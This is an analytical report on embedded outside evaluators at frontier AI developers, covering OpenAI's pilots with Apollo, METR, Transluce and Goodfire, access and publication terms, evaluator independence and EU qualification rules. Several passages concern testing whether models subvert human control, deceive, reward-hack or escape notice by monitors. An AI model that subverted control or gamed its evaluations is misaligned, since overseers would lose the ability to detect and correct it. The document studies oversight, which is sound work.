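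Charnock and colleagues argue that staff who build safety systems may hold tacit knowledge that no document records. Evaluators on site can ask them questions, watch demonstrations and sit in on meetings. The British laser builders and the Glasgow physicists learned in a similar way. At OpenAI, questions that came up during the visit led the evaluators to request a fuller set of transcripts, which they might not have known to ask for from outside.

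### Pledges and conditions

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting a team of outside reviewers with ongoing access. The reviewers would have desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

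The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, responded to these statements and to one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Forum is a network of twelve research organisations, and more than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out. The Forum asks companies to use evaluators who control what they publish, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. It also asks companies to host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where their conclusions differ.

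Three days later, GovAI published much more detailed recommendations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* starts with three subjects: the monitoring of a company's internal AI agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of its models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. The main recommendations are:

- Evaluators should be there continuously, because a developer's systems change too fast for occasional visits.
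- They should have the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.
- They should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer may remove sensitive information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.
- A senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

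Most of these could become clauses in a process standard, because an outsider could verify a quarterly report or a written reason for a refusal. The paper borrows many of them from older industries. For example, US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Those inspectors and examiners act under law, whereas every arrangement at an AI company so far has been voluntary.

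On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas it wants assessors to test and seven principles for how they should work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the developer's tests were too weak, unless the details would help an attacker.

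Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building assessments around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. A claim such as "our monitors would detect this behaviour" gives both sides something definite to argue about. But a company could avoid scrutiny by making fewer or vaguer claims, so someone else would need to decide which claims it has to make.

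### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their main assignments mostly concern whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice, and none is a dangerous-capability evaluation. The pilots can therefore show how well outsiders can check a developer's work in general, but they will provide little direct evidence about eliciting biology or hacking capabilities.

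Apollo Research has the best-documented team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised the team selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

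Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the restrictions on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

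Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a model is scored). Of the four assignments, this is the closest to a standards committee's problem, because Transluce will be judging tests that someone else designed. It will get a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts, and it can run some of its own tests.

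Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the limits:

- OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.
- OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
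- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

The third restriction is the most serious. A main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour can appear in models the public has never seen, as in the Hugging Face incident. If Transluce found such behaviour in an internal model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's public report. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would at least know.

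METR plans two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. This includes failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will have access to saved versions of the model and to training, test and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities and try its own elicitation methods, but only within that run and the agreed resources and safety arrangements. The two organisations have only provisionally agreed on the second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitoring.

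Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside, will embed researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This seems to be the deepest model access of the four, and may be one of the first times an outside organisation has used white-box methods on a closed frontier model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work could make the models safer, but it is weaker evidence of independent checking than the other three.

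The Forum asked in its letter for several organisations, and OpenAI has provided them. Because they have mostly separate questions, their reports will cover more topics but will rarely show whether two competent teams reach the same answer. OpenAI could test this with little effort by having Apollo and METR each assess the same set of transcripts before they discuss their findings.

### Whether this is employee-level access

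Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Von Arx also objects that no assessor can read Slack, where employees message one another.

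The critics are clearly right that Altman has not yet kept his promise. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds OpenAI's description plausible and is glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced the company to hold them.

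OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Some restrictions are reasonable, because Slack mixes safety discussions with personal information and commercial plans, and an assessor who works with several companies could carry secrets from one to another. These reasons do not explain why Transluce cannot publish even a carefully edited finding about an internal model.

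The November agreements still give evaluators better terms than they had a few months earlier. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications teams to approve the published report. METR worked through a remote connection but had access to the model's raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards. Under the November agreements, Apollo and Transluce control their own reports, subject to redactions, and can tell readers when a redaction affects a conclusion.

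Apollo's pilot looks like a partial AAL-2 assessment by the standards of Brundage and colleagues. It lasts months and includes internal records and interviews, but it covers only one of the company's many kinds of risk. Transluce's six-week trial is closer to AAL-1 in length but includes better documents than that level requires. Neither comes near AAL-3, which would let the auditor examine any area of concern.

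### What other developers have done

Anthropic made the first pledge and hosted the first assessment, but it does not seem to have published terms for the permanent team that Amodei promised. On 5 November, METR released a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's development of new models. The report prompted calls for regulation, which shows that outside assessments can influence public debate. It is unclear whether METR did this work under the arrangement Amodei described.

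Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI do not seem to have announced any agreement with embedded evaluators since their leaders spoke in September. They may be negotiating in private, and less than three months have passed. OpenAI has attracted most of the criticism, partly because it has published its terms.

Before the pledges, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. METR could publish the resulting *Frontier Risk Report* without the companies' approval, although the published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A questionnaire is much cheaper than an embedded team and makes it easier to compare companies, but evaluators who only read the answers have few ways to catch mistakes.

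### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

Under the Code of Practice, signatories must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test their models. The EU's AI Office therefore needs a way to tell who is qualified and independent. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations. It had selected the experts partly for their experience with high-quality evaluations.

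The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, proposes scoring evaluators on both qualification and independence. It says evaluators should combine knowledge of a field with skill in evaluation, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. Participants responded positively but raised some concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Commission's AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

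A test of independence is hard to apply in such a small field. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, which helps it meet the financial part of the test. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and controls its access, which might count as operational influence. A strict rule against these controls would disqualify almost anyone who has worked inside a developer, because a company has to screen people before it shows them its secrets. A sensible rule would let developers screen people for security but not reject them for being too critical.

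Developers can also influence evaluators without paying them. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's December 2025 standard for independent evaluations, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot address evaluators' fear of losing future access. An evaluator who wants access again has a reason to be lenient, even if the contract guarantees full editorial control.

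An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the links between the Forum's members, the AI industry and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. Because of these ties, agreement among several evaluators may be weaker evidence than it looks. The ties do not show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has published unwelcome results about companies that gave it access. The evaluators also wrote AEF-1 for themselves, so it has the same weakness as a standard that developers might write for their own elicitation.

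GovAI researchers doubt that excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be practical, because so few people have the expertise. They prefer disclosure, staff rotation and cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Some US bank examiners already must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

The AI Office will hold another online workshop in January 2027, this time on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access and publication rights evaluators should have, and whether a regulator should grade evaluators in public tiers. It also asks how their non-public work, such as work under confidentiality agreements, could count towards their record.

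How to credit confidential work may matter more for standards than any other question on the list. An evaluator who has spent two years inside three developers and published nothing may well be better at finding hidden abilities in a frontier model than one who has published ten papers on public models. If the Office ignores confidential work, it could give her a lower score than a less capable colleague. If it counts that work without seeing it, it has to trust either her own account or a reference from the companies she assessed.

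Embedded assessments can pass on tacit knowledge to evaluators, but the contracts then stop them from taking it elsewhere. An embedded evaluator who joined JTC 21 would be as bound by confidentiality as a developer's own employee, so even a perfect scoring system would not give the committee what she knows. Confidentiality rules, company-managed laptops and cooling-off periods protect developers from their competitors, but they also keep useful lessons from the people who write standards.

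One response is a standard that requires a qualified evaluator and lets that person choose the method. This could work quite well if candidates qualified by finding hidden abilities in a model, because confidential experience would help them pass without their having to disclose it.

If evaluators qualified on the basis of past assignments, developers would influence who qualifies, because they currently choose which organisations to embed. A harsh evaluator might never get a second assignment and would gradually fall behind in the scoring. The Office could prevent this by giving out some assignments itself, since it can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

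The Office could also read the unredacted reports of several assessments and publish recurring lessons for a committee to use, such as which kinds of access most often changed a conclusion, without identifying any company or its techniques. Evaluators' contracts would have to allow disclosure to the regulator, and a standard could require this without revealing confidential information.

### What a pilot on the developer's terms can establish

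If evaluators find a flaw, it matters little that the developer chose where they looked. The gap in Anthropic's monitoring was real regardless of who had agreed on the scope. A favourable report is harder to interpret because, as GovAI researchers warn, developers may invite evaluators mainly when they expect good news.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a company makes 100 safety claims, half of them seriously wrong, and its staff have a fair idea which. They invite evaluators to examine 45 of the 50 sound claims but only 15 of the 50 wrong ones. The evaluators catch four wrong claims out of five, so they expose 12 and miss 3. Only 6% of the 48 claims they approve are wrong, so each approval is quite trustworthy. But of the 40 claims that nobody examined, 35 (88%) are wrong.

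The good results would badly mislead readers who took them as a sign of how the company does everything else. If the evaluators had picked 60 claims at random, they could expect to find about 24 wrong ones, and the public would know that the company had a serious problem. A standard could therefore require evaluators to choose at least part of what they examine. METR's freedom to set its own priorities is a small step in that direction, although OpenAI's agreement limits METR to one training run.

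The pilots can also show which kinds of access are practical. If Apollo's six people spend four months with unreleased models and nothing leaks, other developers will find it harder to argue that such access is too dangerous, whereas a leak would give them a strong argument for refusing it. One success would not prove that the arrangement is safe with less careful evaluators, but it would be better evidence than either side has now.

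The most useful results for a standards committee may be the evaluators' methods and the list of what they were refused. Apollo has promised to publish how it reached its conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested but did not get. If Transluce reports that it could not judge a test without a particular kind of record, the committee could require developers to give external evaluators such records, even if no committee member had ever seen one.
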